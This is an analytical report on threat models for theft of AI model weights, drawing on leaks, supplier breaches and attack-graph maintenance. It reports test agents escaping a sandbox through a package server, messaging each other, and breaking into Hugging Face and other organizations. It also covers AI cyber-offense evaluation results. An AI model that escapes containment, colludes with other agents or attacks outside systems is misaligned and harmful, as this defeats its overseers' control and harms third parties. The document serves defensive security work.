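The best-known leaks of restricted language models, LLaMA and an early model from the French company Mistral, both seem to have come from someone with permission to hold a copy. About a week after Meta began giving LLaMA to approved researchers, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Nobody has publicly established which recipient the copy came from. In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded what turned out to be the Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

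Both developers had chosen to send the files out. Mistral's copy carried a watermark, which only makes sense if the company thought a customer might leak it. The copy was also compressed, which made it easier to share. Neither leak required an attack on the developer's network, so a graph of that network would not have shown how either happened.

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and making images, and the leaked weights of its proprietary image models then circulated publicly.

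Whether the LLaMA and Mistral leaks count as thefts depends partly on how theft is defined. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes theft from leakage, and found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It covers general-purpose AI, so it may not have counted NovelAI's image models. It also notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including the breach of Microsoft's e-mail. That breach is relevant to weight theft because Microsoft also held the weights of OpenAI's unreleased models. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that it had no evidence that the attackers had accessed its AI systems. In March it added that they had got into some of its source code and internal systems.

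#### The Fireworks breaches

The public record became less clear in November 2026, when Fireworks AI disclosed two breaches from the previous month. Fireworks runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. In the first breach, intruders misused the company's internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, quotes the company as confirming that this affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

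The second breach began at an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines on October 24 and ran their own program there. It says they obtained datasets and other AI-related data. The Russian business outlet Инк and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) specifically list model weights. All three articles draw on the company's announcement, so they don't independently confirm one another.

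Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders reached model files, but these are not known to include a frontier model. Fireworks mainly serves models whose weights anyone can download, so the files at risk were probably versions that customers had adapted for their own use. The "incomplete models" may be snapshots from unfinished training. The known cases include two language models that leaked from authorized copies, NovelAI's stolen image models, and the model files that intruders reached at Fireworks. None is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed language model.

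What happened to Fireworks' customers is more informative about paths. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's account, David (2026) traces two of them:

- Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks. An attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's license data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. According to Инк, Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers.
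- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained other credentials, and the attacker used them to publish a tampered extension.

The path through Cursor has the same form as the Drift theft of 2025, in which attackers searched customer records for more keys, so by late 2026 credentials left in stored data were a well-known step. Cursor had issued the key that Fireworks held, so it knew about that connection and tolerated it. It probably did not know that the records behind the key contained further credentials, so it probably missed the second connection. A lab that gives an evaluator or cloud provider access to anything has to draw an edge to that supplier and also look through whatever the supplier can open.

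#### A protection with a gap

In the same month, an attacker broke into NEAR AI, another company that runs models for customers. NEAR AI uses confidential computing, in which hardware hides data from whoever operates the machine. The attacker exploited a flaw in the software that answers requests, which ran inside the protected environment, and could have read customers' confidential requests as the server processed them. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the hardware does not protect against flaws in that software.

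NEAR AI has not reported any theft of weights. But software that answers requests has to be able to use the weights, so an attacker who controls it may be able to read them too. An attack tree that marks a server only as "protected by confidential computing" would leave out this route. NEAR AI says it now examines this software as rigorously as the hardware protection. That implies it already knew about the software but worried about it less, which would make the software's access to the weights a tolerated connection.

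### The developer's own agents as attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them a research prototype, could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents running on these models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test problems.

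Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

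#### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and the timeline in it makes this one of the few cases in which outsiders can separate missing connections from tolerated ones. The test environment had no direct internet connection. Agents could, however, get software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from outside:

```
agent in test environment ──> package server    requests software packages
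package server            ──> internet          fetches packages from outside
```

Each connection had a purpose, and together they made a route out for any agent that could take control of the server.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task tries to use the server to get online, and fails |
| Around May 26 | Agents succeed; an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
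| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop it |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Tests resume with new restrictions |
| July 8–9 | Agents get out again, through a different and previously unknown flaw in the same software |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

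Whether the July route was missing from the attack model or included and tolerated depends on how detailed that model is. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaw, so a graph with one edge for each known flaw would have lacked the connection. But a tree could have used the broader step "leave through the package server", for which there had been strong evidence since May. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and let the tests continue. This was reasonable as a response to individual flaws, but weak given that agents had already left that way.

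According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize in early July that the agents were leaving each other messages, or why it mattered, although one team had seen this in May. An organization can therefore leave a connection out of the model it bases decisions on, even when some of its staff know about it. That team could have recorded the connection in a shared attack tree, but this would have helped only if the people deciding on July 7 had looked at it.

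Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The independent evidence can't settle which account is right. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Most of the warnings came earlier, and what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

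#### How close the agents came to the weights

OpenAI lists code, data and credentials among what the agents took from Hugging Face, but no model weights. On July 19, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and obtained access tokens for the services that manage its secrets and cloud identities. Such services are close to the weights in a lab's permission graph because they determine who can read and decrypt files. OpenAI has not described a path from these tokens to any weights, but an analyst would still want to search for one.

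By July 23, OpenAI believed that its cleanup had shut down every use of the prototype's model family and locked down the weights. It then found another snapshot from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. It also removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them. If a lab can overlook a snapshot even while searching for them in an emergency, leaf d belongs in the tree even when the inventory seems complete.

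#### Whether earlier threat models included them

Some security plans did consider that a model might try to get out. Greenblatt proposed his limit on outgoing data in 2024 partly to stop a model from copying itself out, and the draft SL5 standard also counted misaligned models as a threat. OpenAI had considered it too, since its controls were supposed to prevent unauthorized network activity by models and make it visible.

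The agents don't fit well into any of RAND's classes of attackers, which consist of people. They began with accounts inside the network, like an insider, and could find unknown flaws, like a well-funded group. The developer was paying for them, so pruning an attack tree by the attacker's budget would be meaningless.

Earlier threat models also tended to cover only one AI model acting alone. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package server, and they used it to exchange messages across separate tests. An agent with a 1% chance of finding a way out will usually fail on its own, but if a thousand such agents try independently and the first success becomes available to all of them, the group is almost certain to get out. The attack tree has the same leaves in both cases, but their probabilities are very different.

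OpenAI drew a similar lesson, warning that agents can combine weaknesses into paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Phillips and Swiler proposed attack graphs in 1998 for the same reason.

A fourth kind of miss therefore belongs with the other three, because a model can contain every step and connection and still give the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong place. An analyst who started only from the internet would have had no reason to look at the route through the package server, but a search from the test environment would have found it in two steps by assuming a flaw in one program at a time, as MulVAL allows.

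Other developers had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. "Badly configured" suggests that the testers believed in a barrier that did not exist, which would be a missing connection in an attack graph. A week after that disclosure, *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026) reported that Meta's most advanced coding model had got into another company's systems and changed things there.

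Outside attackers can use agents too. In *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters article published by TechCentral, engineer Matt Suiche said his security company's agents already produced similar results without the latest models. His company sells such agents, so he has an interest in the claim. If he is right, a lab should also reconsider the leaf estimates it based on human hackers.

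### How much the cases prove

All of these judgments were made after the intrusions, and a path looks much more obvious once an intruder has taken it. A large organization has thousands of old accounts and odd permissions, and reviewers go back to the one that mattered. A defender whose list of paths was as long as MulVAL's in the Swedish exercise could truthfully say afterwards that the right path was on it, yet have had no practical way to pick it out beforehand. The fairest evidence is a document or decision from before the intrusion. Microsoft's 2021 decision about old keys and OpenAI's alerts both meet that standard. The other cases rely more heavily on reconstructing events afterwards.

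The known cases are also an unusual sample, because somebody had to discover them.

| Intrusion | Who discovered it | How long after it began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital One | An outsider who e-mailed the bank | About 4 months |
| SolarWinds | FireEye, a security company that was a customer | More than a year |
| Signing key | The US State Department, a customer | About a month |
| Microsoft e-mail | Microsoft | 6 to 7 weeks |
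| xz | An engineer outside the project | About 5 weeks after the first tampered release |

The organization whose system or product the attackers had subverted discovered this by itself in only one of the five cases. An engineer found the xz backdoor while investigating why logins took half a second too long. A slightly better backdoor could easily have escaped notice.

No explained step was unlisted, but defenders look for the types of attack they know, so they probably miss more of the others. Suppose that half of all serious intrusions depend on an unlisted step, and that defenders discover 10% of those and 50% of the rest. Then five out of six discovered intrusions would contain only listed steps, and the chance that all five cases would do so is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. The record is therefore compatible with unlisted steps being common, as RAND suspects they are in attacks by the most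 capable states.

The absence of confirmed thefts from frontier developers has the same weakness. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a state that stole weights would have no reason to announce the theft. Bengio and colleagues describe only the public record, so the true number of thefts may be higher.

A collection of intrusions is also biased in the other direction, because when a lab finds a dangerous permission in its graph and removes it, no intrusion follows and nobody writes a report. The collection includes only the failures of threat modeling, so it can't show how often the method works. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare organizations that had a given security control with similar ones that did not.

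### When the model is wrong but the control is right

Defenders of threat modeling can reasonably reply that a tree doesn't have to predict the intruder's path if it leads the lab to a control that blocks that path anyway. For example, the cut {e} stops a supplier who isn't in the reference tree.

SolarWinds provides the best evidence because customers with different network settings can be compared. Few customers' threat models included a tampered update from this supplier. But the malicious code had to contact its operators over the internet, and some customers did not let their monitoring servers make outside connections. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that it had seen networks where this setting blocked the code and the attackers got no further. A defender could have chosen the setting for reasons unrelated to tampered updates. CISA added that the setting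 would not stop every intrusion and that some agencies could not work with it.

The signing key partly supports the reply. Retiring old keys automatically would have made the stolen key useless, however the attackers got it. But Microsoft already knew that it should replace its keys. Its model, whatever it contained, had led the company to the right control, which Microsoft then stopped applying.

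The e-mail intrusion shows a similar gap. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would probably have stopped the attackers from getting in with a guessed password. That control follows from any tree with leaf a. Microsoft said its current rules would have required it on such an account, but that the account predated them. A control on accounts works only if it covers every account, so the lab still needs a complete list of them. The reply is stronger for controls at the exit because there are fewer places to cover.

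No common control would have caught the code that a trusted maintainer hid in xz. The stable versions of the major Linux distributions were unaffected because they had not yet adopted the new release. Waiting to install new software gives other people time to find a backdoor, but it also delays fixes for known flaws.

OpenAI had the right control in place, and its limits on outgoing traffic stopped an agent that first tried to reach the internet directly on July 9. The agent then went through the package server, which needed an outside connection to work. In terms of cuts, OpenAI had blocked e for the agents but not for a machine that the agents could control. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from the research environment.

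OpenAI points to a second control that it had switched off for the tests, in which another model reviews an agent's risky actions. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record that OpenAI tried. This is promising, but OpenAI chose the records knowing what had happened, and it does not report how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless work. A control that interrupts researchers too often will be abandoned, as Microsoft's key replacement was.

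David's advice to customers of AI suppliers fits the reply well. He recommends restricting what each key can open and which networks it works from, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practicing how to cut a supplier off quickly. Customers can do all of this without foreseeing that an attacker will get in through a cloud provider two companies away. For instance, if Cursor's key had worked only from Fireworks' own network, an attacker elsewhere could not have used it, although one already inside Fireworks still could have.

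The reply therefore holds best for controls close to the asset or at the exit, and it fails most often where a control has an exception. The old key, the old test account and the package server were exceptions to a rule that would otherwise have worked. A lab that relies on limiting outgoing data should list every machine and person exempt from the limit, such as backup services, package servers and staff who move models between sites. It can then search the graph again for each one, assuming an attacker controls it.

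## The work of keeping a tree or graph current, 2024 to 2026

A list of machines exempt from the limit on outgoing data is correct only on the day the lab makes it. An engineer may set up another package server the following week. A tree or graph can go out of date in three ways, and each affects a different part of it:

- The infrastructure changes. Someone adds a server or gives a role another permission, and the graph lacks an edge.
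- The attacker's abilities change. A step that needed an expert becomes one that an AI agent can do cheaply, so the leaf values are wrong even if every edge is right.
- The goal changes. The lab trains a new model or stores another copy, and the diagram lacks a target.

The last of these is easy to overlook because the existing diagram stays correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that one model can create several targets. The company takes snapshots during training, and there is a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A thief might prefer that version because there would be no safety training to remove. If it were kept in a separate store for safety researchers, a tree for the released model could be entirely correct and still omit it.

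### What a machine can refresh

Programs can collect much of what a graph needs, but a tree for weight theft also depends on facts that no scan records.

| Part of the model | Who or what can refresh it | What this can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines, software and connections | Network scans, cloud inventories | Machines outside the lab's accounts |
| Permissions | Exports from the access systems | Keys left in scripts and documents |
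| Known flaws | Public databases, matched to the scans | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Copies of the weights | Searches for very large files | Disks and partners' servers |
| Insiders | Security and personnel staff | Recruits who show no signs |
| Suppliers | Contract managers, suppliers' own notices | The suppliers' suppliers |
| Physical access | Building staff, inspections | Informal habits, such as a propped-open door |
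| Leaf values | Red-team results, expert estimates | Abilities that attackers keep secret |

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from a security group at the web standards organization, calls the best threat models "living documents" and recommends that developers update them whenever they add or change a function. At an AI lab, a new training run or outside evaluator could likewise trigger an update.

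Such triggers catch only announced changes, though regular scans catch many of the others. The lab also needs reviews at fixed dates, because no event inside the lab signals that attackers have improved. Anthropic combines events and dates in its own risk assessments by publishing a system card with each new model and separate periodic reports on the risks from all its models.

### One pass through the cycle

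In each maintenance cycle, the lab collects the current data, compares it with the last version, recomputes the paths and cuts, and has people review any change that opens a new path.

The invented lab with eight edges shows why the cuts need recomputing as well as the paths. An intruder with the engineer's account could control both the backup role, which could read the encrypted weight file, and the test role, which could use the key. Removing any one of edges 1 to 5 stopped this attack. Suppose the lab removes edge 2, the build service's control of the backup role. Some months later, an administrator lets the test role read the weight file so that a researcher can test software on the real model.

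1. The collector exports the permissions again.
2. The comparison lists the test role's new permission, perhaps among hundreds of other changes.
3. The program finds that the engineer's account leads to the weights again, this time through the test role alone. Of the five original fixes, only removing edge 1, 3 or 5 would now work.
4. A reviewer sees this one change, with its path, and asks the researcher whether a dummy model would do.

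If the lab had instead given the test models their own key, which would have removed edge 5, the new permission would not have reopened the route. Two fixes that looked equally good on the original graph therefore differ in how well they still work after later changes.

The program can safely ignore most of the other changes. In a monotonic graph, deleting an edge never creates an attack, so the program only needs to check additions. A new edge from x to y can open a route only if the attacker can reach x, and y helps the attacker reach the weights. However, the program has to add all the new edges before it tests any of them, because two changes may open a route only in combination. For example, one may let the attacker reach x while another links x to y.

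#### Intervals and staff time

If a dangerous permission appears at a random moment and the lab scans every 30 days, the permission exists for 15 days on average before a scan finds it. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long it takes to move the weights out, which was 10 days for the compressed copy in the earlier example. If a thief started as soon as the permission appeared, a monthly scan would fall within those 10 days only a third of the time, whereas a weekly scan always would. The lab would still have to review the result and remove the permission before the transfer ended.

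Two published figures give a rough idea of the labor. *ThreatForest* estimates that a manual session takes up to two hours. At that length, five people meeting once a month would spend 120 hours a year, not counting preparation or repairs. In a test of its own cloud systems, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, spent less than £1,000 on the models but needed its most experienced engineers to sort real problems from false alarms. Neither figure covers the upkeep of a graph around frontier weights. A lab can measure this work by logging how many edges change between scans, how many of those changes open a path, and how long each review takes.

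### Trees and graphs written by language models

Language models can write a tree or graph in minutes, and researchers have tested them on two tasks. The easier is turning a description of an attack into a diagram. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, gave three models the full text of a research paper on each attack. Every graph contained a complete chain from the attack to its effect. Between 65 and 70% of the graphs had no errors, 25 to 30% had one or two, and at most 5% had several. The errors included invented nodes and links that the paper did not support.

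*SynAT* (2026) uses a language model to build attack trees from security posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and problem reports on GitHub. The released dataset contains 1,354 trees. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed and false findings, were 81% for extracting events and 88% for extracting the relations between them. A lab could use such a system to collect newly discussed attacks and check whether its own tree covers them.

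Working out an attack that nobody has described to the model is harder. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose four published attacks on cars. They removed each target attack from their system's knowledge base, hid the car's make and model, and asked eight language models to infer the attack from the vehicle's design. They compared 320 graphs with reconstructions made by hand. Only 178 (55.6%) were logically complete. Of all 320 graphs, 76.9% contained at least one invented element, with rates from 52.5% to 95.0% across models.

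The models did well at the beginning and end of an attack but badly in the middle. The step for getting into the car was at least partly valid in 95% of cases, the step for controlling it in 99%, and the step for running code on the target in only 15%. The code-running step often depended on one manufacturer's software, and attacks on other cars provided no information about that software.

Weight theft probably has the same gap. A language model can guess that an intruder will steal an account and later copy a large file, but it needs a particular lab's permissions to work out which two roles there together expose the weights. Once somebody supplies those permissions, an ordinary graph search can find the route without guessing.

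The exact scores may be unreliable. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the eight language models tested, and it came first. When Pi and colleagues removed the knowledge base, the feasibility scores changed by less than 1.2 points out of 100. This suggests that the models relied mostly on their training, which may have covered the four attacks but could not have covered a lab's private systems.

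*Structured but Fragile* (2026) also tests reconstruction, giving four models less and less information about seven known attack graphs. But every prompt includes the exact number of nodes and edges, which an analyst never has.

There are few direct comparisons between graphs drawn by models and by experts, and they are small. For one hacking exercise in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a human expert drew a graph with nine nodes, and five models drew graphs with four to eight. The four-node graph left out key details such as the target's address, while the other models' graphs contained the essential information. One exercise is not enough to rank models against experts, and a graph with more nodes is not necessarily better.

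*ThreatForest* is closest to what a lab would want for maintenance because it draws trees from a code repository and could run again after every release. It can also pause to ask people which threats are false and which are missing. However, it is weak at matching attack steps to entries in catalogues such as ATT&CK. A panel of language models judged only 29% of its matches defensible, compared with 63% when the same underlying model did the whole job in a single request. The paper attributes the low score to the matching component rather than the tree writing. A lab that looked up countermeasures through these matches would often find the wrong ones.

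Generating graphs is cheap, at between a tenth of a cent and nine cents each in the car experiments. The main burden is checking them. Redrawing the tree from scratch each time would add to that work, because two versions can differ even if nothing at the lab has changed. In one of the car attacks, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a crucial step in five of ten runs. A lab would do better to keep a tree that people have checked and ask the model to propose additions to it.

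### What AI does to an attacker's cost and skill

AISI measures the attacking side with simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

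No model had completed the range before Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's system card reproduces AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with AISI's American counterpart, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights publicly.

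| Published in 2026 | Model | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version never did. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model. A lab that reviews its leaf values only when a developer announces a model could miss such a jump.

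#### How the range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended network because the attacker starts inside with a stated objective, and the designers built in a working attack path. It also has no defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

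A newer range called "Doing Life" adds basic protection: antivirus software on every machine, older protocols switched off and signed network traffic. No model had completed it by July 2026, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. The results suggest that basic protection alone doesn't slow these models much. But the range still has no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a lab whose staff respond to alarms.

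*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27 to 59% on attacks with many stages, but only from 51 to 52% on tasks that required evading detection. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A lab should therefore update each attribute of a step separately, because AI may have cut the cost and skill the step requires without much changing the chance of detection.

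The new model also solved 86 of 226 tasks on real software and devices without planted flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor. It found several previously unreported flaws. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs who look for such flaws a score of 1, on the assumption that they had to do the work themselves.

#### Changing the leaves

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, these models stalled partway through The Last Ones. If a better model cost $85 a run and succeeded 3 times in 10, an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for 11 runs and would have a 98% chance of at least one success. On a real network, each run would also give the defenders a chance to notice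 the attack.

In the reference tree, the range is most relevant to extending an account's permissions (b), because the models start with access and work towards protected data. The skill it tests doesn't make recruiting an insider cheaper. If AI agents cut the invented cost of b from $300,000 to $60,000, the route through extended permissions would cost $50,000 + $60,000 + $200,000 = $310,000, less than the $350,000 for the second copy.

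For a lab that had blocked only the second copy (d), the cheapest attack has fallen from $550,000 to $310,000, which is less than the cheapest attack in the original tree with no defenses. A lab that had fully blocked b, c and d would be unaffected, because a minimal cut depends on how the steps combine, not on what they cost. Labs that rely on making theft expensive therefore have to review leaf values more often than labs that can afford a complete cut.

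The skill needed for a step can also fall. If an agent reduced the skill needed for b from 7 to 3, the hardest step on that route would be taking over the account, which requires a skill of 4.

AISI's trend estimates can help a lab decide how often to recheck leaf values. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold between yearly reviews and 1.6-fold between quarterly ones. The two strongest models since then have exceeded the trend. A lab can't enter task length as a leaf value because it isn't a price, but the trend is clearly a reason to recheck a leaf value from a year ago.

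AISI found that the best open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lab can therefore use test results for the strongest closed models as a fair early guide to what less well-connected attackers may have within the year.

### Whether upkeep is worth its price

Security teams could spend the same money on a continuously updated permission graph, a small tree that rarely changes, or red teams that attack the system without using diagrams.

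The argument for updating a graph continuously is that permissions change often and, once a collector is running, a computer can recheck thousands of edges quickly. The program can also test a proposed permission before anyone grants it. A quarterly red team could take up to three months to find the test role's access to the weights, and might miss it. But if the graph's rules omit a type of edge, even hourly scans will miss it every time.

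A small tree is useful for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as how many sites may hold the weights, whether suppliers can read them, and whether one limit covers all outgoing data. Buildings and hardware can take years to prepare, so a lab needs to make these decisions before there are any permissions to scan. A small tree also goes out of date slowly. The costs in the last example changed the ranking of the attacks but not the three minimal attacks or the cuts. W3C recommends keeping the picture of a system as simple as possible without leaving out parts related to major threats, and recording the threats that a team decides to accept. A five-leaf tree can do both for weight theft, but it can't show an engineer which permission to remove.

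AISI's test of its own cloud provides the best evidence for red-teaming. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that staff spent two weeks using AI models to attack a separate copy of the institute's research platform. They assumed the attacker had an ordinary researcher's access. For less than £150, one model found a chain of five steps that let such a user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it.

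The exercise also tested the alarms, which neither a tree nor a permission graph does. A basic commercial detection system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognized some of the aggressive behavior. Having a model read the source code was the easiest way to start and produced the most serious-looking reports, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took more staff time than the other methods. Letting agents try attacks on the running system gave clearer results.

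Red-teaming has not been shown to be an adequate replacement for the other two. AISI did not run a permission graph on the same platform, so nobody knows whether one would have found the five-step path. A red team that finds nothing may have run out of time or tokens, and red teams can hardly test bribery or a supplier's staff. AI agents used as the red team may also act outside the test. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A lab that uses agents to test whether its weights can be found should therefore use dummy files in a separate environment, as AISI did with its platform.

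For a lab that already has a collector, the continuous graph is probably the most worthwhile of the three, because permissions change most often and a machine can do most of the checking. Red-teaming then adds most by finding routes that the graph lacks. Repairing the permission behind such a route fixes only that instance, but if the lab also adds the missing type of edge to the graph's rules, every later scan will check for the same mistake elsewhere.
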